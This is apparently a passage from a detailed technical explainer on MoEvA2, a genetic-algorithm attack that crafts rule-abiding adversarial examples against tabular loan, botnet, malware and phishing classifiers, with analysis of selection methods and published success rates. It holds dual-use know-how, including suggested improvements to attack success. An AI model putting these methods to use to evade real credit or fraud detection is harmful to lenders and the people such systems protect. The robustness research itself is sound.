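To combine two parents, the algorithm uses two-point crossover: it picks two positions in the list of features and swaps everything between them. Suppose the parents are

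- A: amount 10,000, term 36, rate 1%, instalment 332.14, income 50,000
- B: amount 9,500, term 36, rate 1%, instalment 315.54, income 52,000

and the swapped section contains only the income. One child is then A with an income of 52,000 and the other is B with an income of 50,000, so both still satisfy the instalment formula. Simonetto and colleagues chose this operator because children keep the exact feature values of their parents, which helps to preserve validity. CoEvA2's crossover, which created new values near those of the parents, would usually have broken the formula here.

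Two-point crossover can still break a relation. If the swapped section contains the instalment but not the amount, two valid parents can produce a child with an amount of $9,500 and an instalment of $332.14, the invalid candidate from the worked example. How often this happens depends partly on column order, because adjacent features are more likely to come from the same parent. Placing features that share a rule next to each other might therefore help, although the paper doesn't test this.

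Next comes polynomial mutation, which CoEvA2 also used. In its basic form, the algorithm draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each feature it has decided to change, and calculates

δ = (2u)^(1/(η + 1)) − 1 if u < 0.5, and

δ = 1 − (2(1 − u))^(1/(η + 1)) otherwise.

It then adds δ times the feature's range to the current value. A larger η makes the steps smaller. With η = 20, a common choice, half of all steps are smaller than about 3% of the range. The MoEvA2 paper doesn't give its value of η or the chance that any one feature changes.

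Simonetto and colleagues' mutation operator also leaves immutable features unchanged and keeps the others within their bounds, so candidates never need a penalty for breaking these single-feature rules. The objective g₃ handles relations between features.

The algorithm then scores the enlarged population on all three objectives. It chooses survivors with R-NSGA-III, which ranks candidates by Pareto dominance and tries to keep a varied set. Simonetto and colleagues note that other search algorithms could use the same three objectives.

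After the last generation, MoEvA2 returns its whole population, most of which may be useless to an attacker. Each member must still be tested against all three success conditions, and the attack succeeds if at least one passes. If several pass, the choice depends on the purpose. When Simonetto and colleagues needed one example per record to retrain a model, they chose the one the model misclassified most confidently.

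Checking only the last population can miss successes, because the survival step may discard a valid adversarial example in favour of candidates that do better on one objective. The algorithm already scores every candidate, so an implementer can avoid this with little extra computation by saving any candidate that meets all three conditions when it first appears.

### How can random changes satisfy an exact equality?

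MoEvA2 finds valid adversarial examples for the loan data, even though one of the rules requires the instalment to match a formula. If a search changes the loan amount at random, another random change has practically no chance of producing exactly the right instalment.

One explanation is that the search can leave the amount, term, rate and instalment alone. If there are 28 mutable features and each has a 1 in 28 chance of mutating, about 86% of children have no mutation in these four, and roughly half of all children mutate only in other features. If the parents still had the original loan terms, such a child satisfies the formula exactly, and the search can lower the model's score through features such as income. This requires starting from copies of the original record, because a random start would scramble the loan terms at once.

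Changing the amount and then finding the matching instalment is much harder. The penalty gives some guidance, because an instalment of $320 scores better than one of $332.14. But polynomial mutation doesn't shrink its steps as a candidate approaches the target. Suppose η is 20 and instalments span $1,700. From the old instalment of $332.14, a mutation of the instalment has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing within a cent of $315.54, the match for the $9,500 loan. From $316, the chance is still only about 1 in 8,000. A run with the 2024 settings creates 10,000 children, and most of them don't mutate the instalment.

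The odds improve greatly if the rule allows some error. For the same loan, the chance of landing within a dollar is about 1 in 100. Some tolerance is necessary anyway, because real records contain rounded numbers. The formula gives the original instalment as $332.1431, but a lender would record $332.14. An exact check would give a penalty of 0.0031 and reject a genuine loan.

The 2022 paper requires g₃ to be exactly zero and mentions no tolerance, but the public code allows one. According to TabularBench's documentation, users can set a tolerance for an individual equality or for the check of a whole dataset. The combined attack also takes separate sets of constraints for the search and the final check, so the two could have different tolerances. The documentation doesn't give the tolerance for the instalment rule. That tolerance affects what the results mean, because an instalment that is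 wrong by 90 cents would pass a check with a tolerance of one dollar, but a lender that recalculates instalments to the cent would notice the error.

A third option is to calculate the instalment instead of searching for it. Simonetto and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that optimisation alone does not achieve exact equality, so they included a repair step in CAPGD, their newer gradient attack. When a record breaks an equality that has a single feature on its left side, the step sets that feature to the value of the right side. For the $9,500 loan, it sets the instalment to $315.54. The repair can break other relations or take the record over its distance budget, so the attack still has to check the result.

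MoEvA2's published pseudocode has no repair step. The code documentation lists repair options for CAPGD and for the combined attack, but none for MoEvA2. Adding a repair between mutation and scoring would be simple, and it would let the search change loan terms that it otherwise has little chance of changing correctly. But the attack would then differ from the one in the paper, so its success rates would not be directly comparable.

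The published version of MoEvA2 probably satisfies equality constraints mostly by leaving the features in them unchanged or by coming within the tolerance. The paper doesn't report which features changed in its successful examples, so it is hard to tell how much each matters.

### Units, whole numbers and categories

MoEvA2 does not weight its three objectives, but g₃ is a sum of penalties, and the paper mentions no scaling of them. The units therefore effectively act as weights. In the worked example, an error of one month counts as much as an error of one dollar.

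The choice of scale can change which candidate looks better. In raw units, the $9,500 loan over 36 months has a penalty of 16.61, and the 34-month version has a penalty of 3.16. Dividing each error by its feature's range ($1,700 for instalments and 24 months for terms) reverses the order, with a penalty of about 0.01 for the 36-month loan and about 0.08 for the 34-month loan. Scaling doesn't affect whether a record is valid, because a valid record has zero penalty on any scale. But it affects which invalid candidates survive long enough for the search to repair them. An implementer could divide each penalty by a typical size for its rule, although that also amounts to choosing weights.

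The paper is also unclear about where scaling happens. It defines records as vectors of values between 0 and 1, but writes rules such as "the term is 36 or 60" in ordinary units. The constraint examples in the code documentation also use ordinary units, and the code's MoEvA2 class takes a function for processing records before it measures distance. This suggests the search works on unscaled values and scales them only to calculate g₂. An implementation that searches over scaled values has to convert them back before calculating penalties, or it will compare a term of 0.5 with 36.

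Polynomial mutation produces decimals, which don't suit whole numbers or categories. It could change a count of 7 open accounts to 7.3, for example. According to its description, MoEvA2 enforces rules on single features during mutation. These could include types, but the examples given are bounds and immutability. CoEvA2 kept whole numbers whole, and the simplest way to do the same is to round after each mutation. Rounding can undo small steps, however. A mutation from 7 to 7.3 rounds back to 7, so a count with a narrow range changes only when the algorithm draws a fairly large step.

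When categories are one-hot encoded, mutation or crossover can leave a loan with two purposes or none, even after rounding. An implementer can require the columns to sum to 1, but the search then has to satisfy another equality, and changing the purpose requires two columns to change together. Treating the purpose as a single feature during the search, and expanding it into columns only when calling the model, removes the problem.

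The paper doesn't specify which approach MoEvA2 takes, and the documented parameters of the public class don't show it either. Reproducing the published results should therefore start from the original code. PyPI's *Constrained attacks* page lists the 2022 package, which uses the Python library pymoo for the genetic algorithm and includes example constraints for the phishing data.

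## How does the search decide which candidates survive?

With the settings of the 2024 experiments, each generation of MoEvA2 starts with 200 candidates, adds 100 children, and then removes 100 of the 300. CoEvA2 could drop the candidates with the worst fitness, but MoEvA2 has three objective values for each candidate and no weights to combine them. It therefore uses the selection step from R-NSGA-III, a recent member of a family of multi-objective genetic algorithms. All the algorithms in this family sort candidates into groups by Pareto dominance, but they differ in how they choose within a group that is too large to keep whole.

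### Five candidates

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the budget is 0.2, and the search compares the original record with four changed versions. The last column gives the weighted sum that CoEvA2 would use, without its term for the loan amount.

| Candidate | Score g₁ | Distance g₂ | Violation g₃ | Result | 2g₁ + g₂ + 1,000g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | Does not fool the model | 1.60 |
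| A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | Valid adversarial example | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | Exceeds the budget | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 | Breaks the rules | 2,000.20 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.1 | Breaks the rules | 100.88 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A dominates D because it is better on all three objectives. Every other pair involves a trade-off. For example, C has a lower score and a smaller distance than A, but it violates the rules.

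The weighted sum ranks B first, although B is twice as far from the original as the budget allows. (CoEvA2 had no budget, so B would have counted as a success there.) A would come first if the weight on distance were between 1.6 and about 6.7, but that range depends on the candidates, and someone would have to guess it before the search starts. Srinivas and Deb (1994), who introduced the first algorithm in the family, likewise objected that the solution from a weighted sum depends largely on the weights.

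Sometimes no weights work. Suppose the search had found E, with a score of 0.48, a distance of 0.20 and no violation, instead of A. E is a valid adversarial example, if only just. E beats the original only if the weight on distance is less than 1.6 times the weight on the score, and it beats B only if the weight on distance is more than 1.9 times the weight on the score. Both conditions can't hold, so the original or B always ranks above E. This happens whenever a candidate lies above the straight line between two others on a plot of score against distance. Tree ensembles can easily produce such cases because their scores fall in jumps.

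Pareto dominance doesn't have this problem, since neither the original nor B dominates E, but it also doesn't identify E as the best of the three.

### Sorting candidates into fronts

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) describes the sorting step that the later algorithms share. The algorithm, NSGA-II, pools the parents and children and divides them into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Each later front contains the candidates that are not dominated once the earlier fronts are removed. NSGA-II then fills the next generation one front at a time, starting with the first, until it reaches a front that doesn't fit.

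To do this quickly, the algorithm compares all pairs once. For each candidate, it records how many others dominate it and which others it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. For each candidate in that front, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of every candidate it dominates. Those whose count reaches zero form the second front. In the example, D starts with a count of 1 and the rest with 0. A is in the first front and dominates D, so D's count drops to 0 and D forms the second front alone.

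In the worst case, the work grows with MN² for M objectives and N candidates, compared with MN³ for the naive method. With MoEvA2's three objectives and 300 candidates, MN² is 270,000 and MN³ is 81 million.

NSGA-II is elitist because it chooses survivors from parents and children together, so a good parent isn't dropped just to make room for its children. However, the whole first front survives only if it fits in the population.

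MoEvA2 always gives some of that space to candidates an attacker can't use. The original record is the only one with a distance of zero, so every changed record is worse on g₂ and none can dominate it. Many records close to the original are also hard to dominate. A candidate that obeys the rules and lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.75 can easily be in the first front, because anything that lowers the score further may have to move further. Candidates like B can be in the first front too, because they fool the model by a wide margin, even though they are far over the budget. In the example, three of the four candidates in the first front are useless to an attacker, and dominance can't rank A above them.

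### NSGA-II: keep the candidates with the most space around them

If only part of a front fits in the next generation, NSGA-II keeps the candidates in the least crowded regions. For each objective, it sorts the front and measures the gap between each candidate's two neighbours as a fraction of the objective's full range. The sum of these gaps is the candidate's crowding distance. The candidates at either end of each sorted list get an infinite crowding distance, so the algorithm nearly always keeps them.

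Suppose there is room for only three of the five candidates. NSGA-II discards D first, then must discard one of the four members of the first front. Of these four, the original has the highest score and the smallest distance, B has the largest distance, and C has the lowest score and the largest violation, so all three have an infinite crowding distance. A is in the middle on both score and distance. The gap between its neighbours on score, B and the original, is 0.70 out of 0.75, which contributes 0.93 to its crowding distance. The gap between its neighbours on distance, C and B, is 0.30 out of 0.40, which contributes 0.75. The violation adds at most 1, so NSGA-II discards A, the only valid adversarial example, unless the tie on violation between the three rule-abiding candidates happens to put A at the end of the list and make its crowding distance infinite too.

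This toy case exaggerates the problem, because a population of three has room for little except extremes. In a population of 200, the extremes take up only a few places. More generally, though, Zatarain Salazar, Hadka and colleagues (2024), including Deb, write in *Diagnostic benchmarking of many-objective evolutionary algorithms for real-world problems* that NSGA-II struggles to keep solutions well spread once there are three or more objectives.

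Theoretical work by Zheng and Doerr supports this. They proved that on a simple benchmark with at least three objectives, NSGA-II needs at least exponential time to find the whole front, even with a large population. They trace the problem to crowding distance, which treats each objective separately. With two objectives, neighbours on one list are also neighbours on the other, because a lower value on one always comes with a higher value on the other. With three, A's neighbours on score can be far from it in distance or violation, so the sum of the gaps is a poor measure of how crowded the area around A is.

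That explanation also applies to MoEvA2's three objectives. The exponential bound is less relevant because an attacker needs only one point on the front. The bound concerns the task of finding the entire front, for strings of bits where every possible solution belongs to it.

### NSGA-III: spread candidates over reference directions

Deb and Jain (2014), in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Using Reference-Point-Based Nondominated Sorting Approach, Part I*, developed NSGA-III mainly for problems with four or more objectives. It sorts candidates into fronts as NSGA-II does but replaces crowding distance with a fixed set of reference directions. These are lines from the best corner of the objective space, where every objective is at its minimum, through evenly spaced points on a plane. To choose among the members of a front that doesn't fit, the algorithm

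1. rescales the objectives so that their ranges are comparable;
2. assigns each candidate to the nearest line;
3. finds a line with the fewest survivors so far;
4. keeps a candidate from that line, choosing the closest one if the line has no survivor yet;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 until the population is full.

Three objectives with two steps along each axis give six directions, one for each objective and one halfway between each pair. In the example, the original, B and C are each closest to a different single-objective direction, and A is closest to the direction halfway between score and distance. If there is room for three candidates, NSGA-III picks three of these four directions at random, so A has a three in four chance of surviving.

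NSGA-III can still discard A in favour of another candidate assigned to the same line. Suppose the search also produces F, with a score of 0.25, a distance of 0.12 and a violation of 0.01. F is slightly better than A on two objectives and slightly worse on the third, so neither dominates the other. With each objective scaled to run from 0 to 1, F is 0.024 from the halfway line and A is 0.029 from it. If the population has room for four, NSGA-III therefore keeps the original, B, C and F, and discards A, even though A is a valid adversarial example and F narrowly breaks a rule.

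Most directions also point away from the solutions an attacker wants. A front with three objectives is usually a surface, and the candidates that satisfy every rule lie along one edge of it. With 18 steps along each axis, there are 190 directions, and only 19 of them point to that edge. Some of those 19 lead to records that exceed the budget or don't fool the model.

Wietheger and Doerr proved that NSGA-III finds the whole front quickly on the three-objective version of Zheng and Doerr's benchmark. Their proof requires a population at least as large as the front and many times more directions than the front has points. An attack on a loan with continuous features has a front with far more than 200 points, so this guarantee doesn't cover MoEvA2. The result still suggests that a larger population, with more directions, should lose less of the front.

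NSGA-III isn't always the better choice. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues compared five algorithms on four design and planning problems, with 50 random starts for each setting. NSGA-II and the methods based on reference directions performed almost equally on the easiest problem, a car design with three objectives. Another problem was to set limits on phosphorus pollution in a lake over 100 years, with a tipping point beyond which the damage is irreversible. NSGA-II found 22% of the best known solutions to that problem, while they describe NSGA-III's contribution as limited. They suggest that the reference directions hindered convergence. However, the study tested how well the algorithms covered a front, and an algorithm that covers it badly could still find one usable point.

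### R-NSGA-III: concentrate on preferred points

R-NSGA-III, by Vesikar, Deb and Blank (2018), lets the user concentrate the search on part of the front by naming one or more preferred points in objective space. For each point, the algorithm shrinks a set of evenly spaced directions and moves the set to surround that point. It also adds one extreme direction per objective, then proceeds as NSGA-III does.

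This seems well suited to finding adversarial examples. With a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.2, an attacker could choose a preferred point such as (0.40, 0.15, 0), and most of the directions would lead to or near valid adversarial examples.

MoEvA2 doesn't seem to use the feature this way. Its search doesn't use the threshold or the budget, so it can't place a preferred point inside the region that counts as success. Simonetto and colleagues describe the reference directions only as a way to maximise diversity, and cite a method for spacing points evenly. If MoEvA2 uses 200 evenly spaced preferred points with one direction each, it works much like ordinary NSGA-III. It would also have three extreme directions, which would explain why the public code keeps 203 candidates instead of 200.

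An even spread makes sense for anyone who wants to try several thresholds and budgets afterwards, but for someone who has already fixed both, it uses search effort on variety they don't need.

### Losing valid examples in long runs

In the 2024 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found a case where a longer search found fewer adversarial examples than a shorter one, although it should find at least as many. They attacked TabTransformer, a neural network for tabular data, trained on the Lending Club loans. Their attack, CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack), runs the gradient attack CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. The table gives the model's robust accuracy for different lengths of the MoEvA2 stage.

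| Generations of MoEvA2 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |

CAPGD alone left a robust accuracy of 27.1%, so MoEvA2 succeeded on about 71% of the remaining records when run for 100 generations, but only about 61% when run for 1,000.

The researchers attribute the drop in success rate to the selection step. Once every candidate belongs to the first front, dominance no longer determines which ones to discard, so the algorithm may throw out a valid adversarial example. To check this, they repeated the experiment with a population ten times larger. The success rate then rose more slowly but never fell, and the runs took 3.4 times as long.

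This fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly, because a larger population also weakens the pressure to improve and so may only delay the peak past 1,000 generations. A more direct test would be to count the records for which the search found a valid adversarial example but had none at the end.

The problem also seems to be uncommon. Going from 100 to 1,000 generations lowered robust accuracy in 13 of the study's 20 combinations of dataset and model, left it unchanged in four and raised it in three. All three increases were on the loan data, and only TabTransformer's was clear. In the 2022 experiments on a different loan network, the success rate rose from 95.45% after 50 generations to 97.48% after 100 and 98.45% after 200, although those runs may have been too short to show a fall.

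The instalment formula may explain the loan result. Almost any change to the loan terms breaks the formula, and the violation can be tiny. This could produce many candidates like F, which are slightly invalid but slightly better on the other objectives, and which compete with valid examples for places. Phishing rules mostly concern whole numbers, so there are fewer ways to break one by a tiny amount.

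### Saving valid examples outside the population

Saving successes in a separate archive would prevent these losses. Deb and colleagues describe SPEA, an algorithm by Zitzler and Thiele that predates NSGA-II and keeps an external population of every non-dominated solution found so far. CAPGD does something similar on a smaller scale. It stores the changed record with the best loss so far and returns that record instead of the last one it reached.

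If MoEvA2 saved every valid adversarial example it created, its success rate could not fall during a run, by the definition of success. It would take an experiment to measure how much saving them would raise the rate at 100 generations, which depends on how often the search loses its only valid example.

This kind of archive can be built without fixing the threshold and budget in advance. The search could save each candidate that satisfies all the rules, unless a saved candidate is at least as good on both score and distance. Each newly saved candidate would replace any older one that is no better on either measure. If the search ever created a valid adversarial example for a given threshold and budget, the archive would contain either that example or another with a score and distance at least as low, which would also be valid. Researchers could therefore test several thresholds and budgets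 afterwards without missing any for which the search had succeeded.

Saving examples in a passive archive would change what the search reports without improving the search. If the population loses A, it can no longer breed from A, and later candidates may be worse. SPEA avoids this by letting its archived solutions breed. MoEvA2 could easily do the same, but that would alter the search itself.

### Should an invalid candidate ever beat a valid one?

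MoEvA2 treats rule violations as one objective among three, so an invalid candidate can survive if its score or distance is good enough. Deb and colleagues took a stricter approach in NSGA-II. They changed the definition of dominance for problems with constraints:

- a candidate that satisfies every constraint beats any candidate that doesn't;
- of two candidates that break constraints, the one with the smaller total violation wins;
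- of two candidates that satisfy every constraint, one wins only if it dominates the other on the remaining objectives.

In a companion paper to the one that introduced NSGA-III, Jain and Deb (2013) extended that algorithm to problems with constraints as well.

Among the five candidates, the strict rule ranks the original, A and B first, then D, then C. If there is room for four, it keeps D and discards C, while MoEvA2's sorting keeps C and discards D. D looks like the better choice because it needs only a small repair to become a valid adversarial example. The strict rule also protects A from F.

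The strict rule causes a problem because MoEvA2 starts with 200 copies of the original, all valid. Any invalid child in the first generation would rank behind all 200 and be discarded immediately, so the search could move only from one valid record directly to another. In the botnet data, for example, one rule requires two sums of packet counts, involving 90 features in all, to be equal. Changing one count breaks the rule, and changing a second can restore it. Under the strict rule, both changes have to happen in the same child, whereas with three objectives a candidate can survive between them if the first change lowers its score.

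The better choice probably depends on the rules. For the instalment formula, a random mutation is so unlikely to hit the right value that keeping half-finished candidates may gain little, and the strict selection rule could well do better. For whole-number sums, or for rules such as "the minimum cannot exceed the maximum", a second mutation is much more likely to repair the first. Adding an archive seems the safer first change because it makes this choice unnecessary: valid records are protected, and the population can still contain invalid ones.

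### A comparison of selection methods on images

The CoEvA2 paper reports that NSGA-II gave only limited improvement over its weighted sum, but gives no figures. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) ran a much larger comparison in image recognition, in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*. They attacked five classifiers with 150 photographs, running each pairing of classifier and photograph ten times with each of five selection methods, or 37,500 runs in total. Only the selection step varied. Every version created new candidates by differential evolution, which builds changes from the differences between existing candidates.

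One version minimised a single objective, the model's confidence in the original label relative to the closest competing label. The other four also minimised the number of changed pixels. They used NSGA-II, NSGA-III, AGE-MOEA (a variant of NSGA-II with a different measure of spread) and MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many single-objective problems with different weights.

The single-objective version fooled the models most often, by a statistically significant margin. MOEA/D matched its median success rate of 100% but changed by far the most pixels. NSGA-II changed the fewest, and the newer NSGA-III was in between. In this study, adding the goal of small changes made the attack less reliable.

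These results only partly apply to MoEvA2. The images had no domain constraints, and NSGA-II's crowding distance works as intended with two objectives. The population had only 20 members, and each run stopped 20 generations after its first success, which left little time to lose a successful example. On tabular data, a search guided only by the score would usually produce impossible records, as the attacks that ignored the bank's rules did.

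After the search had finished, Bartlett and colleagues also moved altered pixels back towards their original colours for as long as the model still misclassified the image. For one photograph of a spaniel, this reduced MOEA/D's changes from 6,098 pixels to 3 and NSGA-II's from 16 to 2, which nearly eliminated the difference between the two methods.

The same method could bring some tabular candidates that exceed the budget back within it. B is at a distance of 0.40, so the point halfway between B and the original is at 0.20, which is the limit. If the score changes evenly between them, it is 0.45 at the halfway point, and the model still misclassifies the record. Linear rules that must all hold are still satisfied, because any point between two records that satisfy them also satisfies them. The halfway record would still need a fresh check, because whole-number values may need rounding, which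 can break a rule, and the instalment formula isn't linear.

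## How often does it succeed against neural networks and tree models?

In its first published tests, MoEvA2 found a valid adversarial example for nearly every record on two small neural networks, but for at most 42% of records on any of four random forests. The difference mostly disappeared in later tests that used the same budgets for networks and trees. On average, the search succeeded on about half of the records for both, though results for individual models ranged from none to all.

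### Small neural networks and random forests

Simonetto and colleagues trained both a neural network and a random forest on the loan and botnet datasets, but only a random forest on the malware and phishing datasets. The networks are small, with three hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each. The researchers attacked 4,000 loans, 389 botnet records, 1,308 malicious programs and 1,129 phishing addresses. MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations with a budget of 0.2, except on botnet traffic, where it ran for 1,000 generations with a budget of 4.0.

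The table gives the percentage of attacked records for which the search found at least one candidate of each kind.

| Model | Dataset | Obeys the rules within the budget | Fools the model | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Random forest | LCLD | 99.98 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 100.00 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
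| Random forest | Malware | 100.00 | 100.00 | 39.30 |
| Random forest | URL | 100.00 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

The "obeys the rules" column is nearly uninformative for MoEvA2. The search starts with valid copies of the original record and rarely loses all of them, so the column would be close to 100% even if the attack never fooled a model.

The other two columns show that the obstacles to attacking the forests differed by dataset. On Malware, every program yielded some candidates that fooled the forest and others that obeyed the rules, but only 39.30% yielded a candidate that did both. On CTU-13, the search rarely fooled the forest, even with candidates that broke the rules. On URL, the rules barely lowered the success rate, because nearly every address with a misclassified candidate also had a misclassified candidate that obeyed the rules.

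Either the rules or the distance budget could explain the malware result. One rule, for example, is that the number of imported functions marked as present must stay below the program's recorded total of imports. Distance could matter because switching a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a program imports a certain function, uses a distance of 1, which is five times the budget. The paper describes the "fools the model" column as success regardless of constraints, but doesn't make clear whether those candidates also had to stay within the budget. If they didn't, some of the 60.7% may have failed because of distance rather than the rules.

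The loan data allows the most direct comparison, since the search used the same rules, budget and length against the network and the forest. Of the loans for which it found a misclassified candidate, about 2% had none that also obeyed the rules when the target was the network, compared with a third when it was the forest. Presumably the search found fewer candidates that the forest misclassified, so it was less likely that any of them would be valid.

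For CTU-13, even 5.41% may be too high. The paper reports 389 attacked records, but neither 5.41% nor 7.62% matches a whole number of records out of 389. Both match a total of 407 (22 and 31 records), which is about the number of botnet records in the whole test set. If the forest already missed the extra 18, an unchanged copy of each could have counted as a success. The attack would then have flipped only 4 of the 389, or about 1%. The paper doesn't give the counts needed to check this.

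A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Both loan models have an AUROC of only 0.72, meaning that a randomly chosen bad loan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 72% of the time. Many refused loans are probably close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to reverse the decision. But the botnet network has an AUROC of nearly 1 and failed on every record, while a forest with almost the same AUROC on the same data hardly failed at all.

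Simonetto and colleagues also ran the tree attack that had produced nothing usable on the bank's forest. It found no valid examples on three of the four datasets and succeeded on 8.50% of phishing addresses, about a quarter of MoEvA2's rate. On the botnet forest, it caused misclassification for 13.02% of records, compared with 7.62% for MoEvA2. None of these misclassified records obeyed the rules, and some may have exceeded the budget, but the higher rate suggests the forest may have weaknesses that MoEvA2 missed.

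### Five networks designed for tables

The 2024 study by Simonetto and colleagues tested a wider range of networks:

- TabTransformer uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to relate categorical features to one another.
- RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, which leaves most connections close to zero.
- VIME learns partly from unlabelled records, by reconstructing values that the training procedure has hidden.
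- STG learns gates that switch individual features on or off.
- TabNet works in several steps and uses attention to choose which features to consider at each one.

Every attack had a budget of 0.5, and MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations. The table shows each network's accuracy on the critical class before and after MoEvA2 alone, averaged over repeated runs.

| Network | URL | LCLD | CTU-13 | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
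| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 18.2 | 69.5 → 10.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 59.2 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 23.6 | 68.3 → 0.8 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 67.7 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 56.5 | 67.0 → 24.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 72.3 → 59.4 |
| STG | 93.3 → 58.2 | 66.4 → 55.4 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 68.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 17.5 | 67.4 → 0.8 | 96.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 13.9 |

The search flipped an average of 49% of a network's correct decisions over the 20 combinations. The average was 73% on loans, 63% on phishing addresses, 32% on botnet traffic and 29% on intensive-care patients.

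The choice of network matters at least as much as the dataset. RLN and STG catch about the same share of bad loans, but the search flipped 99% of RLN's correct decisions and only 17% of STG's. The 97.48% from 2022 came from one small network, so it can't be generalized to all neural credit models. On all four datasets, TabNet was the easiest target or tied for easiest, and STG was the hardest or tied for hardest. STG may be more resistant because its gates shut off some of the features an attacker can change, though the study doesn't test this.

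BF*, a search attack by Kulynych and colleagues, provides a rough check on these figures. It treats possible changes as steps through a graph and looks for a low-weight path to a misclassified record. It did better than MoEvA2 in only one of the 20 cases, STG on loans, where it lowered accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 55.4% for MoEvA2. CAPGD, the gradient attack, beat MoEvA2 on several of the other networks, so the table overstates how robust some of them are.

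On WiDS, which has only 30 rules, the distance budget seems to be the main obstacle. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 for CAA, which combines CAPGD and MoEvA2, cut the robust accuracy of the four sturdier networks from 46–64% to 2–8%. But at a distance of 5, the altered record can describe a very different patient.

### Why did botnet detection go from total failure to no effect?

In 2022, MoEvA2 fooled the botnet-detection network on every record, but in 2024 it had no effect on TabTransformer or STG. The later study used a smaller distance budget (0.5 instead of 4.0), a shorter search (100 generations instead of 1,000) and different networks.

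The distance budget probably matters least. In 2022, the researchers tried budgets from 0.5 to 8 on the botnet network and found similar results. In 2024, raising CAA's budget from 0.5 to 5 made no difference to STG or RLN and lowered TabTransformer's accuracy only from 95.3% to 86.5%.

The length of the search matters more. Against the 2022 network, the search succeeded on only 12.92% of records in the first 100 generations, and RLN and VIME also become much more vulnerable in longer runs. The network's design matters too. The search succeeded on every record against TabNet within 100 generations, but results for TabTransformer and STG barely changed even after 1,000.

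The 360 domain rules do not seem to explain STG's resistance. The researchers divided the rules into four groups and repeated CAA with one group removed, then with only one group in force. STG's accuracy stayed at 95.3% every time. Either its score hardly responds to the features an attacker can change, or the score is a poor guide for the search. The rules do matter for VIME, whose robust accuracy fell from 40.8% to 2.4% when the largest group was removed, 324 inequalities such as "the minimum cannot exceed the maximum". CAPGD had no success in either case, so the drop came entirely from MoEvA2.

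### Trees with the same budget

The 2024 study also ran MoEvA2 directly on random forests and on XGBoost, a popular method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The last column instead shows the results of testing the trees on adversarial examples made against the five neural networks, using the most damaging network in each case.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before | After direct search | After examples from the best network |
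|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | URL | 96.2 | 52.7 | 72.4 |
| Random forest | LCLD | 64.3 | 22.3 | 5.3 |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| Random forest | WiDS | 52.2 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| XGBoost | URL | 97.4 | 27.3 | 46.7 |
| XGBoost | LCLD | 68.3 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| XGBoost | CTU-13 | 97.3 | 76.3 | 97.1 |
| XGBoost | WiDS | 80.4 | 38.0 | 60.7 |

Direct search flipped the predictions for an average of 55% of the records that the trees had classified correctly, slightly more than the 49% for neural networks. The 2022 results suggested otherwise partly because the comparison was between forests and two networks that were unusually easy to attack, with no XGBoost models.

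The larger budget probably helped too. The search flipped 65% of the 2024 loan forest's correct decisions, compared with a success rate of 41.51% in 2022, and 45% of the phishing forest's, compared with 31.89%. On the 2022 loan network, though, success hardly rose once the budget passed 0.2. The comparison between forests is only suggestive because the two studies trained different ones, but a larger budget would make sense as a cause if trees require larger individual changes.

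Botnet detection is still an exception. The forest fell only from 95.6% to 92.2%, a loss of about 14 records. It was also resistant in 2022, when the search was allowed eight times the distance and ten times as many generations.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* repeated the attack on forests and XGBoost models for three of the datasets, with the same default settings. XGBoost ended at 16.3% on phishing addresses instead of 27.3%, and the forest on loan data ended at 27.5% instead of 22.3%. Repeated attacks on one model in that study usually varied by less than two points, so chance in the search can't explain an 11-point gap. The gap probably comes from differences in the trained models or the code.

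### Why flat scores make the search harder

A tree model's score changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off. If a borrower earns $50,000 and the nearest income cut-offs in any of the model's trees are $45,000 and $53,000, every income between those two gives the same score.

Pareto dominance makes this worse. If a mutation raises the income to $52,000, the candidate has the same score and rule violation as its parent but a larger distance, so the parent dominates it and MoEvA2 will usually discard it. On a neural network, the same step would probably change the score a little. If it lowered the score, the candidate could survive and be improved by later mutations. On a tree model, a single mutation generally has to cross a cut-off to improve the score, even though polynomial mutation tends to produce small steps.

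Random forests add another difficulty because they average their trees' outputs. In a forest of 125 trees, the number used on the 2022 loan data, changing one tree's output from 1 to 0 lowers the score by only 0.008. Bringing a score of 0.90 below 0.50 takes the equivalent of more than 50 such changes, while a score of 0.55 needs only seven. One change to a record can cross cut-offs in many trees at once, but a record that nearly every tree classifies confidently is still hard to attack. This may be why the accurate botnet forest resists attacks so much better than the loan forest.

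XGBoost's scores are just as flat as the forest's, but it adds its trees' outputs together, so crossing a few split thresholds can have more effect. It lost a larger share of its correct decisions than the forest on three of the four datasets. The forest lost a larger share on WiDS, though it had identified only about half of the critical cases before the attack.

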